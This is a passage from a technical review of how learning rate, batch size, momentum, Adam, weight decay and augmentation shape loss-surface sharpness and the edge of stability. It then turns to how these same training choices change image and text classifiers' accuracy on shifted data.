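They call the climb progressive sharpening. Training tends to increase λmax as long as it is below 2/η. They trained a VGG, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with steps so small that this limit never mattered, and λmax rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay stable along that whole path. The same network trains in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5. Nobody knows for certain why progressive sharpening happens.

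The next phase is the edge of stability. In a smaller network trained with η = 0.01, λmax reached 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the quadratic predicts. For about 200 steps the oscillations were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. It came back down, whereas on a true quadratic it would have kept growing. The loss then continued to fall unevenly while λmax hovered at or just above 200.

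Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, summarise an explanation that they credit to Damian and colleagues. It can be illustrated with a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. If x is the position across the valley, y the position along it, and S(y) the curvature of the cross-section at y, then the loss includes a term ½S(y)x², whose slope along the valley is ½S′(y)x². Gradient descent therefore pushes the weights towards smaller S, and the push grows with x². Wide swings across the valley drive the weights into a flatter part, where the swings die down and progressive sharpening resumes.

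Changing the learning rate during training confirms that it limits λmax. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until λmax settled near 200. After 6,000 steps they cut the learning rate to 2/300. λmax immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit of 300.

For a network at the edge of stability, the learning rate therefore almost determines λmax, so measuring λmax adds little to what the training settings already show. Learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 give values near 400, 200 and 100. Cohen and colleagues saw this relationship in fully connected and convolutional networks, in a small transformer trained on text and in deep linear networks.

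The 2/η limit can also change λmax without affecting what the network computes. For example, rescaling the two-weight network f(x) = abx raised λmax from 2 to 100.01. At a learning rate of 0.05 the limit is 40, so gradient descent can settle at the flatter point but not at the sharper one. The limit does not apply to adaptive sharpness, so only experiments can show whether adaptive sharpness is linked to the learning rate.

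### Mini-batches and batch sharpness

With SGD, λmax usually levels off below 2/η or does not settle. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on one mini-batch, and that loss can be more curved than the average loss over all the data.

A toy case with two weights and two training examples shows the effect. The examples have losses 100w₁² and 100w₂², so each has a curvature of 200 along its own weight and none along the other. The full loss is their average, 50w₁² + 50w₂², so λmax is 100. With η = 0.015, the full-batch stability limit 2/η is 133. Full-batch descent multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.015 × 100 = −0.5 at every step and converges. SGD with one example per step multiplies the weight it updates by 1 − 0.015 × 200 = −2, so the weights diverge even though λmax is below the limit. SGD is stable here only if each example's curvature is below 133, which means λmax must be below 67.

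Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measure this per-batch curvature with a quantity they call batch sharpness. For a mini-batch with gradient g and Hessian H′,

batch sharpness = average of (g·H′g) ÷ average of (g·g)

where both averages run over random mini-batches. It is the typical curvature that a step meets on the surface it is descending. In the toy case it is 200 with one example per batch and 100 with both. With the full batch, it measures the curvature of the full loss along the full gradient, which can never exceed λmax.

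Andreyev and Beneventano trained small fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with a squared loss. Batch sharpness rose and then settled near 2/η at every batch size. λmax settled below that level, and lower still with smaller batches. They also proved that, on a quadratic approximation of the loss, training becomes unstable once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin.

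A plateau does not prove that stability is the cause, because SGD with a fixed learning rate always jitters, even on a flat surface. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore raised the learning rate or shrank the batch in the middle of training. The loss spiked, but only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. The batch-size change is the more informative test because it leaves the full training loss untouched, so λmax is the same just before and just after. Training still becomes unstable, so λmax cannot be the quantity that limits it here.

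Keskar and colleagues popularised the older observation that small batches find flatter minima. This happens because small batches differ more from one another, so the loss on a typical batch is more curved than the full loss. Batch sharpness therefore reaches 2/η earlier, and progressive sharpening stops while λmax is still low.

### How much the batch size matters

Liao and colleagues derive a formula for how far λmax falls below 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the difference λmax − 2/η. Substituting a curvature of 2/η + y into the factor 1 − ηλ gives −(1 + ηy), so

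new x = −(1 + ηy)x − η × (gradient noise along the steepest direction)

average change in y = η(a − ½r × average x²)

Here a is the rate at which ordinary descent increases λmax, and r is the strength of the push towards flatter places. At the plateau y stops changing on average, so the average of x² must be 2a/r. The first equation has to keep x² at that level too. Noise adds η²σ² to x² at every step, where σ² is its variance, so the factor (1 + ηy)² must remove the same amount. That requires y to be negative:

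λmax ≈ 2/η − ηrσ²/(4a)

Averaging over B examples divides the noise variance by B. If a and r stay the same, doubling the batch size should halve the gap.

To test this, they trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01. A fully connected network settled at λmax = 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The effect was much larger in a convolutional network, where λmax was about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. For the fully connected network, the gap from the full-batch value shrank with batch size B as B^−1.27, where the theory predicts B^−1. Increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 therefore cut the gap by a factor of about 45 instead of the predicted 20. The constant a is hard to measure, so the experiments test only how the gap varies with batch size, not how large it is.

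Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no power law that fits the gap across their networks and learning rates. Part of the disagreement may come from how the gap is defined. Andreyev and Beneventano subtract λmax from 2/η, whereas Liao and colleagues subtract it from the value it reached under full-batch descent. With batches of 1,000 in the fully connected network, the first definition gives −7.4 and the second gives 0.4.

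A second result is harder to reconcile with the formula. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD with full-batch descent plus artificial noise. Neither noise of equal size in every direction nor noise matched to SGD's for each weight held λmax below 2/η. λmax fell only when the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, which changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient. In the formula, only the variance of the gradient noise matters, so artificial noise with the same variance along the steepest direction should also lower λmax. The direction of the batch-size effect is well supported, but its mechanism is disputed.

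### The linear scaling rule

Practitioners rarely change the batch size alone. Under the linear scaling rule, they multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. The reasoning is that k small steps with learning rate η move the weights about as far as one step with learning rate kη along the average of the k gradients, if the gradients change little between steps.

The rule keeps the ratio η/B, often called the noise scale, constant. If single-example gradients have variance v, the random part of one step has variance η²v/B. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance downhill is proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated variance is proportional to ηv/B. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work by Smith and colleagues in which the behaviour of SGD at equilibrium depended mainly on η/B.

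But a constant noise scale does not guarantee constant sharpness. Consider one weight whose curvature varies between examples, with mean λ and standard deviation s. The average over a batch has variance s²/B. One step multiplies the expected squared distance from the minimum by (1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B, which is below 1 only if

λ + s²/(λB) < 2/η

Suppose that the curvature varies a lot, with s = 10λ. The limit on λ is then (2/η) ÷ (1 + 100/B):

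| η | B | η/B | 2/η | Largest stable λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 200 | 18.2 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.001 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.001 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 1.8 |

While batches are small, the variation between them dominates, and the limit on curvature depends almost entirely on the noise scale, η/B. Once batches are large enough to resemble the full data, the limit approaches 2/η and falls as the learning rate grows. Networks trained with the same noise scale can therefore differ tenfold in the curvature they can sustain. Increasing the batch size alone raises the limit. At η = 0.01, it rises from 18.2 with batches of 10 to 182 with batches of 1,000.

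### Momentum raises the limit for large batches and lowers it for small ones

Most practical training adds momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients:

velocity = β × old velocity + gradient

new weights = old weights − η × velocity

The effect of momentum on stability depends on whether successive gradients cancel or accumulate. In full-batch descent at the edge of stability, the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other, so successive gradients have opposite signs. The velocity is then 1 − β + β² − … = 1/(1 + β) times the latest gradient. Steps are therefore smaller than without momentum, and the limit on λmax rises to 2(1 + β)/η, which is 3.8/η for the common value β = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues found that λmax climbs to this higher limit and levels off there.

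When batches are small, the gradients are mostly noise and do not alternate in this way. Each gradient keeps moving the weights for many steps, by a total of η(1 + β + β² + …) = η/(1 − β) times its size. The sharpness limit therefore falls to 2(1 − β)/η. At β = 0.9, the effective learning rate η/(1 − β) is ten times the nominal one.

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, observed both levels in small image classifiers. They define batch sharpness slightly differently, by taking the ratio for each mini-batch first and then the average. With η = 0.01, the plateaus are:

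| Momentum β | Small batches, 2(1 − β)/η | Large batches, 2(1 + β)/η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 380 |

At β = 0.9, the small-batch and large-batch levels differ by a factor of 19 at the same learning rate. λmax changes even more than batch sharpness, because small batches also widen the gap between them. Nesterov momentum, a variant that evaluates the gradient a little further ahead, has the same small-batch level, but its large-batch level is 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)), or about 136 in this example.

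Andreyev and colleagues also derive an exact stability limit for one weight with variable curvature. In the notation used above for the linear scaling rule, it is

λ/(1 + β) + s²/((1 − β)λB) = 2/η

The first term dominates when batches are large and the second when they are small, and the formula interpolates between the two. In the experiments on 8,000 images, small batches were those with at most 16 examples. The transition is wide and includes much of ordinary CIFAR-10 training, so neither the large-batch nor the small-batch formula is accurate there.

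Andreyev and colleagues raised momentum β from 0.9 to 0.95 during training, with batches of 16 and η = 0.004. This halved the small-batch limit from 50 to 25, and the loss spiked as expected before training settled again. In another test, with batches of 4, they compared momentum of 0.9 at η = 0.001 with plain SGD at η = 0.01. The effective learning rate η/(1 − β) is 0.01 in both cases, and λmax settled at about the same level. But the weights followed different paths, so the two runs reached similar sharpness at different solutions. Andreyev and colleagues have not proved that batch sharpness itself governs stability with momentum, so they treat it as an empirical indicator.

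### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Adam divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If p is that size, the weight has an individual learning rate of η/p. The relevant curvature then has to take p into account:

preconditioned sharpness = λmax of the table with entries Hᵢⱼ/√(pᵢpⱼ)

Take two weights that do not interact:

| | Curvature | Gradient size p | Curvature ÷ p |
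|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 400 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| Weight 2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The raw λmax is 400 and comes from weight 1, but weight 2 is the steeper direction after Adam's rescaling. Plain gradient descent at η = 0.01 would be unstable here, because 400 exceeds its stability limit of 200. Adam at η = 0.001 is comfortably stable, because its limit is 38,000.

That limit comes from Adam's version of momentum, which averages past gradients instead of adding them up. Each new gradient enters with weight 1 − β₁, where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. Replacing η by η(1 − β₁) in the full-batch momentum limit gives

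preconditioned limit = (2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

and for the usual β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that in full-batch training the preconditioned sharpness typically settles at this value.

When the weights start to oscillate in a steep direction under Adam, their gradients grow, the preconditioner p grows with them, and the steps shrink. Training becomes stable again without moving to a flatter region, so the raw λmax can keep rising. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests this as one reason why Adam tolerates such a wide range of settings. Under plain gradient descent the learning rate is fixed, so the weights have to move to a region of lower curvature for training to become stable again.

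The raw λmax of an SGD network is not comparable with that of an Adam network, because the first has a ceiling that depends on the learning rate, while the second has no fixed ceiling and depends on the history of the gradients. If the Adam network has a λmax of 2,000 and the SGD network has 200, the difference may come only from their step rules. Preconditioned sharpness does not solve the problem, because it uses the preconditioner p, which is part of the optimiser's state and not of the trained network.

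The theory of Adam with mini-batches is less complete. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-32, a residual image classifier, trained with Adam and batches of 1,000. Late in training, the preconditioned sharpness of the training batch was 0.16 to 0.27 times 38/η. It still scaled as 1/η, as expected if stability limits it. The preconditioned version of batch sharpness levelled off at about 3/η to 4/η. The learning rate therefore seems to control sharpness here too, but the constant is unknown because no one has yet derived the stability limit that would explain these numbers.

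### Learning-rate decay and stopping time

The formulas above assume a constant learning rate, but most training runs lower it towards the end. Each reduction raises the limit on sharpness and lets progressive sharpening resume. If the learning rate decays to zero, 2/η grows without bound, so the final λmax depends on how long the network kept training after the learning rate dropped.

Two networks that finish training with the same learning rate and batch size can still differ in sharpness, because sharpness also depends on the learning rates used earlier. In *The instabilities of large learning rate training*, Wang and Roberts (2023) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST at learning rates high enough to cause repeated instability, then cut the learning rate to a stable value at different times. Later cuts led to a lower peak λmax afterwards, except at the two highest initial learning rates,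 where the peak rose for the latest cuts. Andreyev and Beneventano found that when the learning rate was cut during mini-batch training, λmax rose but stayed below the level of a network trained at the lower rate from the start.

The stopping time can reverse the effect of the learning rate on sharpness. In many of the networks Cohen and colleagues studied, runs with different learning rates followed nearly the same path until each reached its own sharpness limit. A run at 0.02 moves along this path twice as fast as a run at 0.01, so after the same number of steps it is usually sharper if neither has reached its limit. Later the order reverses, because sharpness stops rising at 100 in the faster run but continues to 200 in the slower one.

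With cross-entropy loss, λmax often falls again at the end of training, because the loss curvature shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident. A network that quickly fits its data enters this phase early, so it can look flat.

This may explain an apparent exception to the rule about small batches. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. In part of their grid, larger batches led to a more than tenfold drop in training loss, and the Hessian shrank at the same point, so the large-batch networks there were flatter. They used a constant learning rate and, in most of their work, cross-entropy, so a likely reason is that the small-batch networks never fitted the data well enough to become confident.

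### Weight decay and data augmentation

Weight decay can raise λmax in networks with normalisation layers because it shrinks the weights. When a normalisation layer follows a layer of weights, multiplying those weights by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. A perturbation of fixed size therefore changes the output more when the weights are smaller, and halving the weights multiplies the curvature with respect to them by four.

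Training settings determine how large these weights become. The loss does not change as w grows or shrinks in proportion, so the gradient g is perpendicular to w, and every step makes w a little longer. By Pythagoras, |w|² increases by η²|g|². Weight decay of strength γ reduces it by about 2ηγ|w|². The two balance when

|w|² = η|g|²/(2γ)

The gradient also scales with the weights, as |g| = G/|w|, where G is its size when w has length 1. Substituting this gives |w|⁴ = ηG²/(2γ), and the curvature is proportional to

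1/|w|² = √(2γ/η)/G

If G stays the same, quadrupling the weight decay doubles the curvature, and quadrupling the learning rate halves it. In both cases, the curvature can change while the network computes the same function. This calculation applies to plain SGD once the weights have stopped growing, which can take a long time. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which weaker weight decay gave smaller Hessian eigenvalues.

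The stability limit still applies to such networks, and Cohen and colleagues confirmed this for networks with batch normalisation. If weight decay shrinks the weights until λmax reaches 2/η, training starts to oscillate. The oscillations enlarge the gradients, which makes the weights grow again.

Data augmentation affects sharpness less directly. The stability limit applies to the loss that the optimiser minimises, which with augmentation is the loss on altered images, so 2/η need not be the ceiling for λmax measured on the original images. Augmentation also makes the training data harder to fit, so under cross-entropy it probably delays the late fall in curvature. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) trained small convolutional networks on augmented CIFAR-10 images with batches of 128, and λmax still settled close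 to 2/η. They did not train matching networks without augmentation, so their results do not show how much it changes sharpness.

### Networks that never reach the limit

A network reaches the edge of stability only if progressive sharpening raises λmax to 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in shallow networks, in wide networks and on easy tasks. When the learning rate is very small, 2/η is so high that training ends before λmax reaches it. In all these cases λmax stays below 2/η, and the learning rate alone is not enough to predict λmax.

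In wide networks, how close λmax gets to the limit of 2/η depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. Noci and colleagues compared two conventions for this scaling. Under the neural tangent parametrisation, the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model and its Hessian hardly changes. λmax falls further below 2/η as width increases, and at infinite width it does not depend on the learning rate. Under the other convention, μP, the internal features keep changing at any width, and λmax rose to nearly the same level, close to 2/η, in narrow and wide networks. Even under a version of μP designed for deep networks, λmax levelled off further below 2/η in deeper networks.

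The evidence also covers some kinds of training better than others. Full-batch experiments cover many architectures and both squared and cross-entropy loss. The work on batch sharpness and momentum comes mostly from small image classifiers trained with squared loss, because computing curvature averaged over many mini-batches takes a lot of compute for large models. Many of the networks in robustness studies were trained with cross-entropy, momentum, weight decay and a decaying learning rate together. For these networks, theory predicts whether changing one setting will raise or lower λmax more reliably than it predicts the value λmax will reach.

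## How the same training choices change accuracy on shifted data

Training settings can change accuracy on shifted data without acting through sharpness. They often do so by changing performance on the original task, since a setting that improves a network there usually improves it on shifted data too. Settings also influence which input features a network relies on and how much it retains from pretraining.

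### In-distribution accuracy and effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers on the ordinary test images and on many altered or newly collected ones. One of the new sets, ImageNetV2, was made by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. All 78 classifiers that used no special robustness technique did worse on it, but their ranking barely changed. On rescaled axes, a linear fit between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on ImageNetV2 explained practically all the variation (r² = 1.00). The same kind of fit for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, had an r² of 0.95.

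In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For models trained on CIFAR-10, r² was 0.995 on a newly collected test set, 0.990 on the foggy images in CIFAR-10-C and 0.940 on its images with altered brightness. Changing the model size, regularisation, optimiser settings, training time or number of training images moved models along the line but not off it.

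The rescaling stretches the axes near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues replace each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2.

They also give a simple model that produces such a line. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ, centred at μ and −μ. A linear classifier that separates them along a direction θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves μ a fixed distance in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so this last move hardly matters, and

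Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, classifiers with in-distribution accuracies of 84.1% and 97.7% reach about 75.8% and 91.9% on the shifted data. In-distribution accuracy is the only property of the classifier that affects its accuracy on the shifted data, as long as the classifier does not depend on the direction of the shift.

Where such a line holds, a setting that lowers sharpness and raises in-distribution accuracy will make flat networks look robust. On the foggy images, in-distribution accuracy explains 99% of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy, leaving only 1% for sharpness or anything else to explain. That figure comes from a very wide range of models, and the unexplained share is larger among networks of nearly equal accuracy.

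Taori and colleagues call in-distribution accuracy a confounder and remove it by subtraction:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy that the line predicts from in-distribution accuracy

They give the example of one classifier with 80% accuracy on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and another with 90% and 76%. Suppose the line predicts shifted accuracies of 68% and 79%, respectively. The first classifier then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −3, even though the second gets slightly more of the shifted images right.

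Most of the robustness techniques tested provided almost no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points.

Correcting for in-distribution accuracy can change a study's conclusion. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that larger models in DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, lost less accuracy under gradual changes to the images. But after removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy, the correlation between model size and shifted accuracy was −0.36. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models before testing whether models that do well on one shifted test set also do well on another.

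But effective robustness measures only gains in shifted accuracy beyond those predicted from ordinary accuracy. If flatness improved ordinary accuracy, and shifted accuracy rose along the line as a result, effective robustness would stay at zero even though flatness had helped.

### Where the line fails

On some shifts, in-distribution accuracy is a poor predictor of shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital, where the staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's samples. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

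Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is another exception, with an r² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, r² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their Gaussian model, in which the linear relationship holds if the shift scales the spread of the data equally in every direction, but can fail if the shift changes the shape of the distribution.

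The relation can also be curved. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that on PACS, which tests image classifiers on an unfamiliar artistic style, the last few points of in-distribution accuracy brought especially large gains in shifted accuracy. On CivilComments, which tests toxic-comment detection across demographic groups, the gains levelled off. Miller and colleagues' rescaling did not always straighten the curves, so researchers have to check the baseline for each test set before using effective robustness.

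Pretraining can move models to a different line. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from networks trained from scratch. The weight decay used in fine-tuning also changed the trend, so in this case a training setting affected effective robustness.

### Fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

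The clearest examples of a setting that changes shifted accuracy at nearly constant in-distribution accuracy come from fine-tuning. CLIP learns from images and captions collected from the web. It can classify ImageNet photographs without any ImageNet training, by matching each image to captions that contain the class names. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, compared this original model with fine-tuned versions:

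| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Average of first and third models' weights | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets by about 5. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and fell on renditions and on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models recovered the lost accuracy. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) builds the same kind of averaging into small added modules, which avoids storing two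 complete models.

The learning rate had a large effect on shifted accuracy. In a smaller CLIP model trained for 10 epochs, rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but shifted accuracy differed by as much as 8 points. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered shifted accuracy by 8. Someone who tuned the rate on ImageNet alone would choose a less robust model. This is one way the CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues examined could be both flatter and less accurate under shift.

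Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the loss with a theory that a very small network can illustrate. It has two feature weights, b₁ and b₂, and one output weight, v:

f(x₁, x₂) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The new output weight starts at v = 0, and x₂ = 0 in every fine-tuning example. Training only v gives v = 1, which produces the correct answer for every input.

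Training all the weights in very small steps changes v and b₁ but not b₂, because x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data. These steps keep v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1. The network fits all of this data when v × b₁ = 1, which happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. But for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it then outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because b₂ did not change along with v and b₁.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If v starts at 1, the network already fits the data and nothing changes. They therefore suggest training the last layer first and then all the layers. Their experiments with real networks used six in-distribution datasets and ten shifted test sets:

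| Layers trained | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The learning rate for fine-tuning was chosen by in-distribution accuracy from six candidates per dataset (three for ImageNet). Choosing the rate and stopping time by accuracy on the shifted data instead narrowed the difference, but training only the last layer was still more accurate than training all layers, at 67.1% versus 61.3%. On CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of CIFAR-10, training all layers was more accurate, at 92.3% versus 82.7%.

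In the theory, distortion happens even with infinitely small steps, so a high learning rate cannot be its only cause. A higher rate probably makes the distortion worse by moving the weights further from their pretrained values in the same number of epochs.

### Large learning rates and spurious features

A large learning rate can make a network trained from scratch more robust. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in the test data. In its version of Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit has a typical colour in 97.5% of the training images, but colour carries no information about the digit in the test images, so a network that relies on colour does well in training and badly on the test.

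Most of the experiments used plain SGD with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and training continued until the network classified every training example correctly. Results were averaged over at least three runs per setting, and the learning rate was raised until training diverged or accuracy collapsed. Accuracy on shifted data generally rose with the learning rate. Across the rates tried, a ResNet-18 ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% on Colored MNIST, and a ResNet-50 ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% on Double MNIST, where a second, brighter digit is the spurious feature. However, a fully connected network stayed between 35.2% and 35.4% on MNIST-CIFAR, where the task is to recognise an object and the spurious feature is a digit beside it.

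They also varied other settings one at a time in a ResNet-18. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on shifted data in each series. ASAM is a form of SAM based on adaptive sharpness.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 24.3–47.5% | 88.1–96.4% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 26.0–46.2% | 85.4–96.6% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 25.9–46.4% | 85.6–95.7% |
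| Weight decay | 71.7–89.7% | 24.2–47.1% | 86.8–97.1% |
| Strength of ASAM | 68.7–91.0% | 26.3–34.1% | 85.7–95.8% |

Changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum moves accuracy on shifted data across very similar ranges. All three may produce the same effect, because raising momentum from 0.1 to 0.99 multiplies the effective learning rate η/(1 − β) by 90, and smaller batches raise the noise scale η/B. All three also affect λmax, so each is a possible confounder.

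Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that does not need sharpness. Early in training the network relies on the spurious feature, so it gets the typical examples right and the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, and cross-entropy punishes confident errors heavily. Take a two-class problem with 2.5% exceptions, where the network favours the class that the spurious feature suggests by a score difference of 2:

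| Score difference | Loss on a typical example | Loss on an exception | Exceptions' share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 6.0025 | 98% |

Tripling the scores doesn't change any prediction, but it makes the exceptions dominate the loss, which pushes the network away from the spurious feature. This pressure is weaker with a small learning rate, so the network can keep using the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions.

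As evidence, Barsbey and colleagues show that accuracy on shifted data correlates strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training. But the learning rate could drive both quantities, just as it could drive both sharpness and robustness. Barsbey and colleagues also report early signs that the wide minima found by large learning rates are associated with less use of spurious features, so their experiments don't rule out a role for flatness.

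On Colored MNIST, a high initial learning rate still improved accuracy on shifted data when the rate was cut to a tenth after 1,000 steps. Such a cut lets sharpness (λmax) grow again, so final sharpness and shifted accuracy can depend on different parts of the same training run.

A large learning rate can also help in fine-tuning. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on celebrity portraits in which hair colour and gender are correlated. Accuracy on the worst-performing group improved as the learning rate increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, ranging from 40.9% to 48.2%. These rates include the 3 × 10⁻⁵ that hurt CLIP, so the size of the learning rate alone does not explain the damage to CLIP. A likely reason is that CLIP already had robust features that fine-tuning could degrade, whereas the portrait classifier mainly needed to become less dependent on a misleading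 feature.

### SGD and Adam under shift

Naganuma and colleagues trained over 20,000 models to compare three non-adaptive optimisers (plain SGD, SGD with momentum and Nesterov momentum) with two adaptive ones (RMSProp and Adam). They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and optimiser-specific settings using in-distribution validation accuracy, running between 200 and 1,160 trials per optimiser and dataset. The number of trials differed between optimisers, but this usually didn't disadvantage Adam. On the Office-Home image dataset, for example, Adam had 699 trials and momentum SGD had 200.

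When they selected models by in-distribution accuracy, a non-adaptive optimiser had the highest shifted accuracy in 11 of 12 tasks. These are the averages of the ten selected models in five of them:

| Shifted test | Momentum SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, new artistic style | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| Photographs with swapped backgrounds | 79.0% | 75.6% |
| DomainNet, clip art | 56.0% | 55.7% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 50.1% | 33.1% |
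| Rotated digits | 93.1% | 95.8% |

The differences vary too much for "SGD is more robust" to be a useful rule. The swapped backgrounds give the cleanest large comparison, because those networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and the best in-distribution accuracy was the same for both optimisers. The 17-point difference on CivilComments comes from a pretrained language model, so it may partly reflect how fine-tuning changed existing features. On CIFAR-10-C, momentum SGD averaged 42.9% and Adam 42.1%, a difference too small to matter when the standard deviation among models was almost 7 points.

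Naganuma and colleagues also compared models with similar in-distribution accuracy. In the most accurate group, momentum SGD usually still did better on shifted data. This comparison is similar to measuring effective robustness, but the groups were about ten percentage points wide, so models in the same group could still differ considerably in in-distribution accuracy.

How models are selected can matter more than the optimiser. In another version of Colored MNIST, the usual link between colour and label reverses in the test data. When Naganuma and colleagues selected models by in-distribution accuracy, every optimiser reached about 10% test accuracy with the standard network, because the selected models relied on colour. When they selected on the test data instead, the best RMSProp model reached 89.3% and the best momentum SGD model 34.2%. The adaptive optimisers could memorise the training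 set without learning the link between colour and label, which happened to help because that link was reversed at test time.

### Augmentation that resembles the test

Data augmentation can raise accuracy on shifted data by making the training data more like the test data. CIFAR-10-C includes noisy images, so a network trained on images with added noise has already seen similar corruptions. That exposure may explain its advantage over a network trained without augmentation, regardless of how augmentation affects its sharpness.

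Average accuracy across corruption types hides whether a gain is limited to a few of them. Three of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C are noise. If noise augmentation adds 20 points on each of those and nothing on the other 12, the average rises by 4 points. The network then looks moderately more robust in general, although it is much better on noise and no better on blur or fog. Reporting results for each type, or testing on corruptions unlike the augmentation, would reveal the difference.

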